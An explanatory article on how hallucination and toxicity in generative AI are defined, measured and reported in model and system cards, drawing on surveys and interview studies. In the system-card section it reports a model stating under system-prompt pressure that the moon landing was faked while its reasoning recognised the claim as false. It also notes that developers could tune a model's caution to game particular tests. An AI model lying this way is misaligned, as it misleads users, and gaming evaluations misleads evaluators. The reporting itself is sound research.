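# How developers evaluate and document hallucination and toxicity in generative AI

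## What are hallucination and toxicity, and how are they documented?

Generative AI models produce new text, images or sound on request. The most familiar are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text. This procedure doesn't guarantee that the text will be true or civil. Researchers call false or unsupported statements in the text "hallucinations" and call abusive language "toxicity". Many developers test for one or both and publish some of the results in documents such as model cards and system cards.

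### Hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. The word comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception with no external stimulus. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews objections to the term, including the philosophical argument that a language model does not misperceive anything but is indifferent to truth. A ghost story written on request is not a hallucination, because the user did not ask for facts. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, therefore distinguish hallucination from creativity, though they acknowledge a grey zone between the two.

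"False" and "unsupported" are separate faults. A factuality error is a hallucination judged against the world: the statement is false. A faithfulness error is a hallucination judged against a given source: the source does not support the statement. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example from summaries of BBC news. An article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London did not mention the year of the election. One model's summary placed the election in 2016, which was right. The article did not support the date, so adding it was a faithfulness error, but it was no factuality error. (The BBC's own summary had added the year too.)

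Conversely, a summary can be faithful to its source but false. For example, a travel article might say that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah, when it is Riyadh, and a summary might repeat the error.

Maynez and colleagues accepted in principle that a summary could add true details that the article didn't contain. But in the summaries they checked, which came from 2020 models, over 90% of the hallucinated details from outside the article were wrong.

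A verdict of hallucination therefore needs a reference. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call the reply a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on general questions might call it correct. Their remedy is for every test to specify a reference world *W* (a document, a database, the actual world) and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. Given these, a function *T* assigns each claim *c* in the answer to an input *x* one of three values: true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if

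*T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c*.

Under this rule, a claim nobody can verify is "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination, whereas Maynez and colleagues count any words the source does not support. Two teams could therefore score the same summary differently without either making a mistake.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error counts as a hallucination when the model expresses doubt. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors because, unlike hedged guesses, these give the reader no warning. They would count hedged guesses separately, along with abstention, where a model declines to answer because it does not know. Only 35% of the 91 papers in their audit defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers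 should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

### Toxicity

Toxicity is rude, abusive or hateful language, but there is no common definition, so its exact meaning depends on the test. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, point out that researchers have labelled effectively the same data "toxic", "hateful", "offensive" and "abusive". A remark can be lawful but against a platform's rules, and toxic in one dataset but not in another, even when each standard is applied consistently.

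Hate speech is narrower than toxicity. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Telling someone "You make me sick" for personal reasons is abusive but falls outside that definition. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) similarly distinguishes hate speech, which always has a target, from toxic language, which may just be aggressive swearing.

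Stereotyping attributes a trait to a whole group, and it can be polite. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, mention calling people with disabilities "inspirational", which can demean them while sounding like praise. A test for rudeness would miss this, and it would also miss a courteous guide to building a bomb. For content like the bomb guide, developers use harmful-content tests, which check whether a model complies with requests for content that a written policy forbids. The opposite fault is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request.

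Whether a sentence is toxic also depends on how someone uses it. "Immigrants are scum" is hate speech when a speaker asserts it, but Röttger and colleagues label as non-hateful a complaint that quotes those words and calls such statements deeply hurtful. Similarly, Berezin and colleagues note that a slur that is an insult from an outsider may be a mark of solidarity among members of the group.

### From a concept to a published figure

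To publish a hallucination or toxicity score, evaluators narrow the broad concept to an exact definition, write or collect test items, run the model on them, have a grader score the outputs, combine the grades into a summary number, and report that number in a document. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The grader can be a person, a trained classifier (a program that assigns labels to text) or another language model.

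An evaluation can go wrong as early as the definition. Wallach and colleagues, who draw their account of measurement from the social sciences, argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to a measuring instrument. Two widely used stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) only a high-level definition, leaving them to decide whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. The problem extends beyond stereotypes. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness".

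The test items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and an unrepresentative sample skews the score. For example, how well a model answers film trivia is poor evidence of how well it answers questions about drug doses. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of the benchmarks drew their items only from readily available datasets.

A model's outputs vary with the wording of the request, with access to tools such as web search, and with chance, since developers usually let a model pick each next piece of text partly at random. Kim and colleagues ran Meta's Llama models under several sampling settings. They got identical wording only 34% of the time, although their labels for the answers agreed 85% of the time. This suggests that a score is easier to reproduce than the exact text behind it.

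Grading can also introduce errors. In 81.3% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, at least part of the scoring used exact matching, which accepts only an answer identical to the stored one and so can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. Classifiers can misjudge sentences whose meaning depends on context. Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers, all from 2020 or earlier, on sentences that quote hate to denounce it, and three got no more than a third of the sentences right. The fourth got 79.8% right, but it also missed at least 90% of the openly derogatory sentences, so it was probably just flagging very little. A chatbot that quoted abuse to condemn it could have received a bad toxicity score from a classifier like the other three.

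A hallucination rate depends on its denominator, and more than one choice is defensible. Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other 10. Its hallucination rate is 30% of all questions, 33% of the questions it attempted, or 75% of the questions it did not answer correctly. Comparing rates is also difficult because only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often cannot tell whether a small gap between two models is just noise.

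A document may report a hallucination or toxicity figure without the definition, settings, grader or denominator behind it. Liu and colleagues ask what is being measured when someone claims to have cut hallucinations by 40%, a question that can't be answered without those details.

Evaluators judge the whole sequence by two standards, construct validity and reproducibility. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Reproducibility is whether another team, following the report, would get the same result. A test can be reproducible without being valid. For example, a program that counts swear words gives every team the same count, but it misses politely worded stereotypes and flags friendly swearing. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly (accuracy on textbook algebra questions), from a construct,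 which needs a definition and indirect indicators (mathematical reasoning). Problems arise when someone measures a criterion but reports it as a construct, for instance by presenting the share of trivia questions answered correctly as "truthfulness".

Evidence that benchmarks measure what they claim to measure is patchy. Bean and colleagues found some argument for construct validity in 53.4% of the articles they reviewed. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 document from NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

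### Model cards and system cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes to describe a model's uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed this one- to two-page format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their template has nine sections, including basic details, intended use, metrics, evaluation data, quantitative analyses and caveats. In the metrics section, the developer explains why they chose their measures and how they estimated the uncertainty, and in the evaluation data section, they name the datasets and explain why they used them. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues put most weight on breaking results down by groups of people, because a good average can hide a bad failure for one group.

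One of its two worked examples is a card for the Perspective API toxicity classifier, which estimates how likely readers are to perceive a comment as toxic. The card defines "toxic", says that crowdworkers labelled the training comments, and describes a test set that evaluators made by inserting different identity terms into template sentences. Version 1 of the classifier did badly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", but version 5 treated the terms more evenly. The card is clear and useful, but the classifier was easy to document because it had one task, its output was a score, and someone had already decided which test sentences were toxic.

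The template suits a chatbot less well. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating Uncertainties* that earlier research on documentation assumed that the relevant facts about a model are knowable and that developers have established practices from which to report results. The template rests on the same assumptions. Its "Quantitative analyses" section is for evaluation results, but to fill it in for hallucination, a developer must first choose a definition, a reference, a grader and a denominator, with no settled practice to copy. No list of test tasks is complete for a model that can write about almost anything. Mitchell and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty in 2018, when they wrote that machine learning had no standard stress tests and no standard format for reporting them, and that a card's accuracy relies on the integrity of whoever writes it. They recommended outside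 audits as a complement. A card mostly reports what is now called first-party evaluation, by the model's own developer, while an audit is third-party evaluation, by someone else.

A system card covers a model together with its safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests or replies. A bare model may produce abuse that a filter then removes, so the same release can score high on toxicity without its safeguards and low with them. The card for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, describes the original, but users may be running a modified version. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain modified versions were 21 times more likely than their parent models to produce toxic content.

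### What counts as a correct answer

Once a test has named its reference, a grader can check an answer for hallucination against it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an answer names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The prize went to Jon Fosse, so the answer is wrong no matter who grades it. Some claims are hard to check because sources conflict or records are missing. Still, two graders who disagree can usually go back to the reference and find that one of them made a mistake.

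Judgments of toxicity often can't be checked against a source. Berezin and colleagues treat toxicity as a property of an event, never of text alone. The event consists of the words *x*, the context *C* and the audience *a*, and it is toxic when the audience perceives a breach of relevant norms and feels stress as a result. An obscene message in Chinese would score low if the recipient couldn't read Chinese. Two people who disagree over whether "I don't like you" is toxic may both be reporting their reactions accurately. Taken literally, the definition would make testing before release very hard, since test outputs have no real audience yet. A weaker but more usable version of their point is that a detector that scores isolated text estimates how an assumed audience would react, so its makers should state which audience they assumed.

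A toxicity test can have right answers if it leaves out the sentences that people disagree about. At least four out of five trained raters agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the sentences that Röttger and colleagues wrote. But the team had deliberately left out kinds of content, such as humour, on which their interviewees and the earlier literature reached no consensus.

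## What do developers' published reports say about the two properties?

A survey found that the reports developers publish with new models contain, on average, little detail about hateful or violent output. The survey did not cover hallucination, so the evidence on that comes from individual system cards. Two long cards from September 2026 report hallucination tests, but the tests are too different to compare their results.

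### A survey of 186 release reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined the reports that came with 186 models released between 2018 and the third quarter of 2025. They searched developers' websites for technical reports, model cards, system cards, blog posts and press releases, so results counted even if they were not in the model card. They also collected 248 sources published after release, including academic papers and public leaderboards. Of these, 211 came entirely from third parties, and 17 came from developers writing only about their own models. In the other 20, a developer reported results for both its own model and other companies' models.

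Annotators scored the reports in seven categories: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, differences in performance between groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. The scores measure how much detail a report gives:

- **0:** the report contains no evaluation in the category.
- **1:** it mentions the subject vaguely, for example by stating that the developer checks for it.
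- **2:** it gives a concrete result but says little about the method, such as a percentage on a named benchmark.
- **3:** it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put the result in context.

The two cost categories had slightly different criteria, since a developer reports hardware or energy use there instead of benchmark scores.

None of the seven categories covers hallucination. The closest to toxicity is sensitive content, which includes hate speech, targeted violence and culturally offensive imagery. The two match only loosely, because a report could score 3 for a thorough account of whether the model helps people plan violence, without measuring how often the model's own language is abusive.

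The scale also rates how much detail a developer reports, not how sound the evaluation is. A developer that fully documented a toxicity test that used a poor classifier could score a 3, while one that ran an excellent test but described it in a single sentence would score a 1 or a 2. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that nobody can assess the quality of an evaluation until the developer has disclosed enough about it.

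The paper's headline averages are 0.77 for first-party reports and 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The 0.77 must cover a different sample from the release reports alone, probably one that also includes the evaluations developers published after release. The paper gives the same number as the average for academic developers' release reports, but every other sector scored lower (0.56 each for industry and non-profits, and 0.36 for government organisations), so the average for all release reports must be below 0.77. Weighting the paper's quarterly averages by the number of models in each quarter gives about 0.56 for the 186 release reports. Both the 0.77 and the 0.56 are below 1, the score for a vague mention.

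The third-party figure of 2.64 needs a caveat too, because the team found most of its third-party papers by searching for evaluations in each category. So a paper on hate speech is in the sample because it evaluates hate speech, whereas a release report is there because a developer released a model. The figure also seems to leave out categories that a source didn't address. Third parties published almost nothing on moderators' working conditions, and a zero in one of the seven categories would cap a source's average at 2.57, below the reported figure.

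Two things contribute to the gap between first-party reports and outside research. Developers often report nothing, and researchers who write a whole paper on a subject usually describe their method. A regression in the same study found that the odds of a higher score were roughly 9 to 106 times lower for first-party reports across the seven categories (log-odds ratios between −2.22 and −4.66). But a regression can't correct for how the sources got into the sample. It is safer to conclude that release reports give little detail in absolute terms, and that readers are more likely to find a detailed evaluation in outside research.

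Outside research can fill much of the gap in developers' reports on toxicity and hallucination, since anyone with access to a model can test what it writes. Outsiders can't do the same for facts that only the developer knows, such as moderators' pay. Third parties also concentrate on popular models, mostly those from the US, followed by those from China. Less prominent models may have neither a detailed release report nor an outside evaluation.

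### Reporting on sensitive content

Sensitive content was the best-reported of the seven categories, but its average score across the 186 release reports, calculated from the quarterly figures, was only about 0.91. The table gives the average for each quarter from 2021, with the number of models in brackets. The three models from before 2021 all scored 0.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
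| 2021 | 0.50 (4) | 0.00 (1) | no models | 3.00 (2) |
| 2022 | 0.00 (1) | 1.40 (5) | 1.50 (4) | 0.86 (7) |
| 2023 | 1.75 (4) | 0.45 (11) | 1.00 (12) | 1.00 (11) |
| 2024 | 1.11 (18) | 1.33 (15) | 0.59 (22) | 0.89 (19) |
| 2025 | 0.79 (14) | 0.55 (22) | 1.36 (11) | outside the study |

The score fell to 0.55 in the second quarter of 2025, the lowest since the same quarter of 2023, then rose to 1.36 in the third quarter, the highest since early 2023. The total number of points rose only from about 12 to about 15, while the number of models fell from 22 to 11. A rise like this can come from a change in which developers released models, even if none of them wrote fuller reports, so it is weak evidence that reporting improved.

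Average scores for sensitive content vary widely among the developers that Reuel and colleagues show individually. Google averaged 2.0, Meta 1.75 and the Canadian company Cohere 1.67. Anthropic (1.33) and OpenAI (1.29) scored about the same as two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Z.ai (1.43) and DeepSeek (1.2). The French company Mistral averaged 0.45, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, scored 0.

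An average of about 1 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that every report mentions the subject vaguely, or that a third of them describe a full evaluation and the rest don't mention it. In the first case, developers would need to describe their tests more fully, and in the second, most of them would need to start reporting tests at all.

Over the whole period, the clearest declines were in other categories, especially environmental costs and bias. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in some detail for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The decline in bias reporting matters for abusive output because a politely worded stereotype can pass a hate-speech test, as the previous section explained. A developer that keeps its hate-speech test but drops its bias test no longer reports such stereotypes.

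### System cards in September 2026

The study's data end in 2025, and developers have since published some very long documents. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, and Anthropic's were the longest. Some of the documents reported dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation of this kind.

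A long card can still omit results. *Claude Opus 4.5*, an earlier system card review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, complained that Google's short document on Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly described a test without giving its result. The review found several instances of the same omission in Anthropic's 150-page card for Opus 4.5. On the scale that Reuel and colleagues used, a test described without a result would score about 1.

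OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model card in the first three days of September 2026, and the two cards show what a detailed account of hallucination and abusive output now contains. They are not typical of the industry. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a companion to the article by Campsie and colleagues, indexes 28 models from nine developers, 16 of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic has also published a newer card, for Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The newer card still appears to cover harmlessness and honesty separately, judging by the section numbers in his review.

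#### Hallucination

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a hallucination test based on real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI removed identifying details, then measured whether the new model's response contained any factual error and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. It calls the share of responses with at least one factual error the "response-level hallucination rate", so a response with one error counts the same as a response with ten.

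OpenAI reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement was largest at settings where the model spends little time reasoning. The card shows the error rates in a chart, but the accompanying text doesn't state them. It also doesn't give the number of conversations, the grader, or whether the model could search the web. By contrast, the card's section on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads) gives exact figures, reporting that robustness to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

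The strength of this test is that its questions came from actual users, unlike a list of trivia questions. OpenAI warns that the conversations are unusually error-prone and that the rates therefore overstate how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use. Selecting conversations this way can also make the newer model look better than it is. Suppose two equally accurate models each get 10% of questions wrong, but their mistakes don't overlap. On a test of only the questions the older model got wrong, the older model would tend to fail again and the newer one would look almost perfect. OpenAI notes a similar effect in its section on jailbreaks, where earlier models do badly partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. How much the effect matters for hallucination depends on which models produced the flagged conversations, and OpenAI describes them in the card only as "prior models".

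Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. It instead uses a public benchmark, AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions on 41 topics. Anthropic gave the model no web search or other reference material. A grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, with abstentions counting as zero.

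Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the error bars, and above all other Claude models. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more incorrect ones. It therefore hallucinated more than Mythos 5 by the simplest measure, incorrect answers as a share of all questions.

Yet elsewhere in the card, Anthropic writes that Mythos 5.1 "hallucinates less than previously released models". That sentence refers to a separate automated audit, in which two other AI models put Mythos 5.1 through about 4,100 scripted investigations. One of the audit's measures is "input hallucination", which means inventing or misrepresenting file contents, tool output or earlier user messages. These are faithfulness errors, whereas the AA-Omniscience mistakes are factuality errors. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other, so the two statements can both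 be true, but a reader who saw only one would be misled.

The card's section on honesty and hallucinations also includes MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own stated belief under pressure. Mythos 5.1 did worse than other recent Claude models. It sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked when a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) pushed it to, although its reasoning showed that it recognised the claim as false. Such an answer is closer to lying than to a gap in knowledge. For this test, Anthropic reports the number of prompts (904) and a 95% confidence interval.

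#### Hateful and abusive output

On abusive output, both cards rely on harmful-content tests. A classifier that scored the model's language for toxicity would be measuring something else.

OpenAI's main test uses difficult conversations drawn from real use, and the score is the share in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. OpenAI ran it without the finished product's protective filters. A smaller test, which combines forbidden text requests with images, also has a hate category. Astra improved on most categories of that test but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hate. OpenAI describes the decline as not statistically significant, but the accompanying text does not include the number of hate items. Without that number, it is hard to know how reassuring the lack of significance is, because a small test can miss a real decline.

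Anthropic sent its model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It reports the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 96.94% (± 0.21) |
| On claude.ai, with its system prompt | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |

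Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 5.33% of the requests without the instructions in the system prompt and to 0.47% with them. The instructions also reversed its ranking against Opus 5, so readers of a card that published only one of the two rows would not have seen that which model ranks as safer depends on the system prompt. Anthropic also reports that the rate of over-refusal on harmless requests about sensitive subjects was 0% without the system prompt and 0.34% with it.

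These figures are a poor measure of hate speech because they pool all 16 policy areas. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, where the model would often refuse the main request and then offer related practical details. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such replies as failures even when they discouraged drug use. The card's table of contents lists sections on child safety, self-harm, political bias and elections, but none on hateful or abusive language. The scoring rule would also presumably count a reply that refused to help but insulted the user as harmless, because it would not have facilitated the requested harm.

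The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports a slightly lower harmless-response rate than that of Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Here too, the change in the headline rate for harmful content gives almost no indication of whether the model became more or less abusive.

The next table shows what the relevant sections of the two early-September cards contain. "Not stated" means the section's text does not give the information.

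| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Main hallucination test | Private set of ChatGPT conversations that users flagged for factual errors | Public part of AA-Omniscience |
| Web search | Not stated | None |
| Number of items | Not stated | 41 topics; number of questions not stated |
| Grader | Not stated | Not stated |
| Margin of error | Not stated | Error bars in a chart; no figure in the text |
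| Result in the text | "Substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | Net score of 0.57 |
| Test against a given source | None in the hallucination section | "Input hallucination" in an automated audit, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Hateful or abusive output | Hate is a category in a test with images; the text reports a decline that is not statistically significant | No section of its own; one pooled rate for 16 policy areas, with a margin of error |

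If Reuel and colleagues' scale covered hallucination, both main tests would probably score a 2. Each developer describes a real test and reports a result, which is much more than the average release report offers on sensitive content, but both omit details outsiders need to interpret the result fully. Anthropic's account is easier to check because other teams can obtain the public questions, while OpenAI's conversations are private.

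### Why the two hallucination figures cannot be compared

Readers can't tell which model hallucinates less by comparing OpenAI's response-level hallucination rate with Anthropic's net score, and they can't convert one number into the other without more data.

The net score does not determine a hallucination rate. Let *c*, *w* and *a* be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly and declines to answer. Then

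*c* + *w* + *a* = 1 and *c* − *w* = 0.57.

Many combinations satisfy both equations. A model could answer 57% of the questions correctly and abstain on the rest, or it could answer everything, with 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Its hallucination rate, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, would be 0% in the first case and 100% in the second. Readers can't tell from the 0.57 alone which case is closer to the truth, but they can find out from a second chart in Anthropic's card, which separates correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

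OpenAI's rate depends on the length of the response. Suppose each factual claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being wrong, and that errors are independent of each other. A response with one claim then contains an error 2% of the time. For a response with *k* claims, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98^*k*,

which is about 33% when *k* is 20. The model is equally reliable claim by claim in both cases, but its response-level rate is more than 16 times as high when it writes at length. AA-Omniscience gives each answer a single verdict, so extra claims do not add up in the same way.

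The tests also treat abstention differently. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would get a net score of 0 on AA-Omniscience, far below Mythos 5.1. It would apparently get a perfect score on OpenAI's test, because a response that makes no factual claims contains no factual errors. A developer that wanted a good score could train its model to be more cautious for OpenAI's test and somewhat bolder for AA-Omniscience.

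Finally, the questions come from different populations. OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had made errors, while AA-Omniscience covers a fixed range of topics regardless of how earlier models performed on them. Even converting perfectly between the two scoring rules would not remove this difference.

The comparison would be better if both companies had used the same benchmark, but it still wouldn't be reliable. Campsie and colleagues point out that developers who report the same test may use different subsets of the questions, different tools, or different limits on how long the model can reason. Anthropic takes most of its figures for competitors' models from those competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, so a single table can mix results obtained in these different ways.

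Comparisons are more reliable between models that one developer tested together. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results for their older models beside those for the new one, so OpenAI can say that Astra makes fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same conversations. Readers can't simply compare scores across a company's successive cards to see, for example, whether its models have become less abusive over three years. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that readers should generally not compare scores from its earlier cards with the new ones. Anthropic notes that its figures for older models differ from those it first published because of routine updates to its evaluations.

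## Why do developers leave out properties they consider important?

Some developers say they leave hallucination and toxicity out of their documentation because they can't find a test that suits their model or don't know how to run one. Others say they could run a test but lack the time, see no commercial benefit, or believe it's someone else's job. Most of the evidence comes from small interview studies, which can show that a reason exists but not how common it is.

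### Four developers and what they left out

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub, two websites where developers share models and code. Fourteen had fine-tuned an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. Nine of the 17 also let the team analyse their model cards and similar documents.

One participant, P7, works in industry on a model that handles both images and text. He tested it for demographic bias with FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by race, gender and age. FairFace was easy to add to his code, and other developers used it, so he could compare his model with theirs. He did not test for hallucination, because he "rarely sees companies using such benchmarks", and he concluded from this that hallucination was a "very hard problem to solve" for models like his. But the rarity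 of these benchmarks doesn't show that the problem is hard. Developers may just not have adopted them yet, and won't if each waits for the others to go first.

P3, who fine-tunes language models for research, said he would document "whichever is the easiest and most quantifiable" property, and picked reliability. He left out toxicity and bias, which he called "way too hard" because, like sarcasm, they vary between cultures. They do vary, but he could still report them and state which audience the test assumes. Tang and colleagues point out that other researchers have measured both properties across cultures. P3 also asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses", so he might not have published a bad toxicity score even if he had trusted the test.

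P1, who works at a startup that makes small, efficient language models, said, "I think it is technically possible to measure hallucinations or bias," but his company put efficiency first because it could market efficiency. When the company built a model for a particular customer, it tested much more, to prove that the model worked in the uses the customer cared about. This is some of the best evidence in the study that incentives matter, since the company's staff and skills were presumably much the same in both cases. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a model with one known use is also easier to test.

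P4 helped build a language model in an academic research group. Members of his team tried out the model informally to see what went wrong, but he wanted to know what kinds of hallucinations it produced and how often. Without a systematic process, the team could only give readers the general warning that language models are known to hallucinate, with no details specific to their own model.

Some of the documents also list risks without indicating how often they occur. One card that Tang and colleagues reproduce, for example, lists "hateful, abusive, or violent language" and false statements presented as fact among the things the model may generate.

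### Is the problem uncertainty?

Tang and colleagues explain these omissions mainly as responses to uncertainty, which they divide into kinds.

Normative uncertainty is doubt about whether to report a property at all. Programmers who share their work openly are used to short, practical instructions, and some participants doubted that anyone wanted more. P6, who makes models for creative writing, said his users skip the documentation and ask him questions on Discord. P4 wrote at length about ethical considerations but never received feedback on the section about bias and limitations.

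P3 and P7 showed epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what can be known. Both doubted that they could measure the property in question, or that an accepted way of measuring it existed.

Developers who do decide to test are then unsure how to design the test and present the result. P6 left standard benchmarks out of his card because they test skills such as mathematics and he knew of no good benchmark for storytelling. P13, who builds models from scratch, complained that some competitors report only the more lenient of two scores on an instruction-following test, which makes fair comparison difficult.

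The last kind, ecosystemic uncertainty, is about who should evaluate and document these properties when one group publishes a dataset, a second trains a model on it, a third fine-tunes the model and a fourth puts it in a product. P11 saw no need to report bias that came from a published dataset, and thought other people might be checking for it. P5's team pasted the same disclaimer into every card it made. P6 wanted a licence that freed him from all responsibility for how people used his model.

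"Uncertainty" describes P4 and P7 well but fits P1 poorly, because he believed that tests existed and knew why his company had not prioritized them. Tang and colleagues report his commercial motive, but they classify it as uncertainty about how much to disclose when priorities conflict. This makes a business decision sound like a gap in knowledge, and the two need different remedies.

### Public tests that practitioners could not use

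Complaints about measurement also come from people who have tried it, which makes them harder to dismiss as excuses. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose jobs included measuring such harms and who often wanted to use public tests. Six worked for large technology companies, three for AI startups, two for large companies in other industries and one for a non-profit.

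A system causes representational harm when it demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others, or ignores its existence. This overlaps with toxicity, and a slur against an ethnic group is an example of both. But a personal insult can be toxic without saying anything about a group, and a list of talented footballers that includes only men is a representational harm even though it contains no toxic language. The interviews are therefore indirect evidence about toxicity testing, although the participants did discuss some tools for detecting toxic text, such as the classifier Llama Guard.

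No more than two of the 12 participants used any one public test, and five said they could not use any of them. An earlier paper on the interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), counted many of the reasons. The last column of this table sorts the reasons by kind, but differently from the paper.

| Reason | Participants (of 12) | Kind |
|---|---|---|
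| The test may not measure what it claims to | 11 | Measurement |
| The test is too general for the product | 11 | Measurement |
| The model may have seen the test during training | 6 | Measurement |
| Judging the harm takes cultural or other context | 6 | Measurement |
| Licensing or security rules prevent use | 3 | Cost |
| There is no time to look for public tests | 2 | Cost |
| The work needs social science expertise | 2 | Skill |
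| The commercial incentive is weaker than for other harms | 2 | Incentive |
| Rivalry favours tests the company can call its own | 1 | Incentive |

Participants made specific complaints about the validity of datasets and benchmarks. One researcher examined a dataset that was supposed to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the samples only contained words about gender. Another participant said that every public benchmark their team used had some rows that made no sense. Others wanted tests for customer service or office work but found only general ones. Some datasets labelled a sentence as hate speech without recording which group it attacked.

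The counts exaggerate how much more measurement matters than incentives, because the interviewers went through a list of seven possible problems and asked about each one that a participant had not raised. The list included validity and fit with the product but not commercial incentives. Prompting can't fully explain the difference, however, because reliability (whether a test gives similar results when repeated) was also on the list, and no participant reported rejecting a test for lack of it. Harvey and colleagues suggest that most tests had already failed on validity or fit before anyone thought to check their reliability.

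Many participants built their own tests from private data. A model card with no toxicity result may therefore come from a developer that tested for toxicity but didn't publish the result. Confidentiality agreements stopped some participants from answering certain questions even in anonymous interviews, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer withheld a result or never ran a test.

### Scores that nobody acts on

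Even when a team finds a test it accepts, it may struggle to act on the results. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on existing language models, and 17 of them had trouble turning results into improvements. These teams were evaluating products for their own use, so the study is more about testing than documentation.

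Hallucination mattered a great deal to some developers. One who worked on medical records said that a single wrong word could negate an entire clinical report. Yet 12 of the 19 participants began with "vibe checks", informal trials in which someone uses the system and judges whether its answers seem right. Some consulted public leaderboards when choosing a model, but none ran a full benchmark suite on a finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

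At one company that makes case-management software, the staff met to agree on what to measure and found that they had all been talking about different things. They settled on groundedness, which is whether a customer's documents support the answer (an ungrounded answer contains a faithfulness error). They chose it partly because it was the option people were "rejecting the least". The participant who described the meeting then asked her colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" The best answer she got was that they would monitor for trends. Nobody would tell her whether a bad score could lead the company to withdraw the product.

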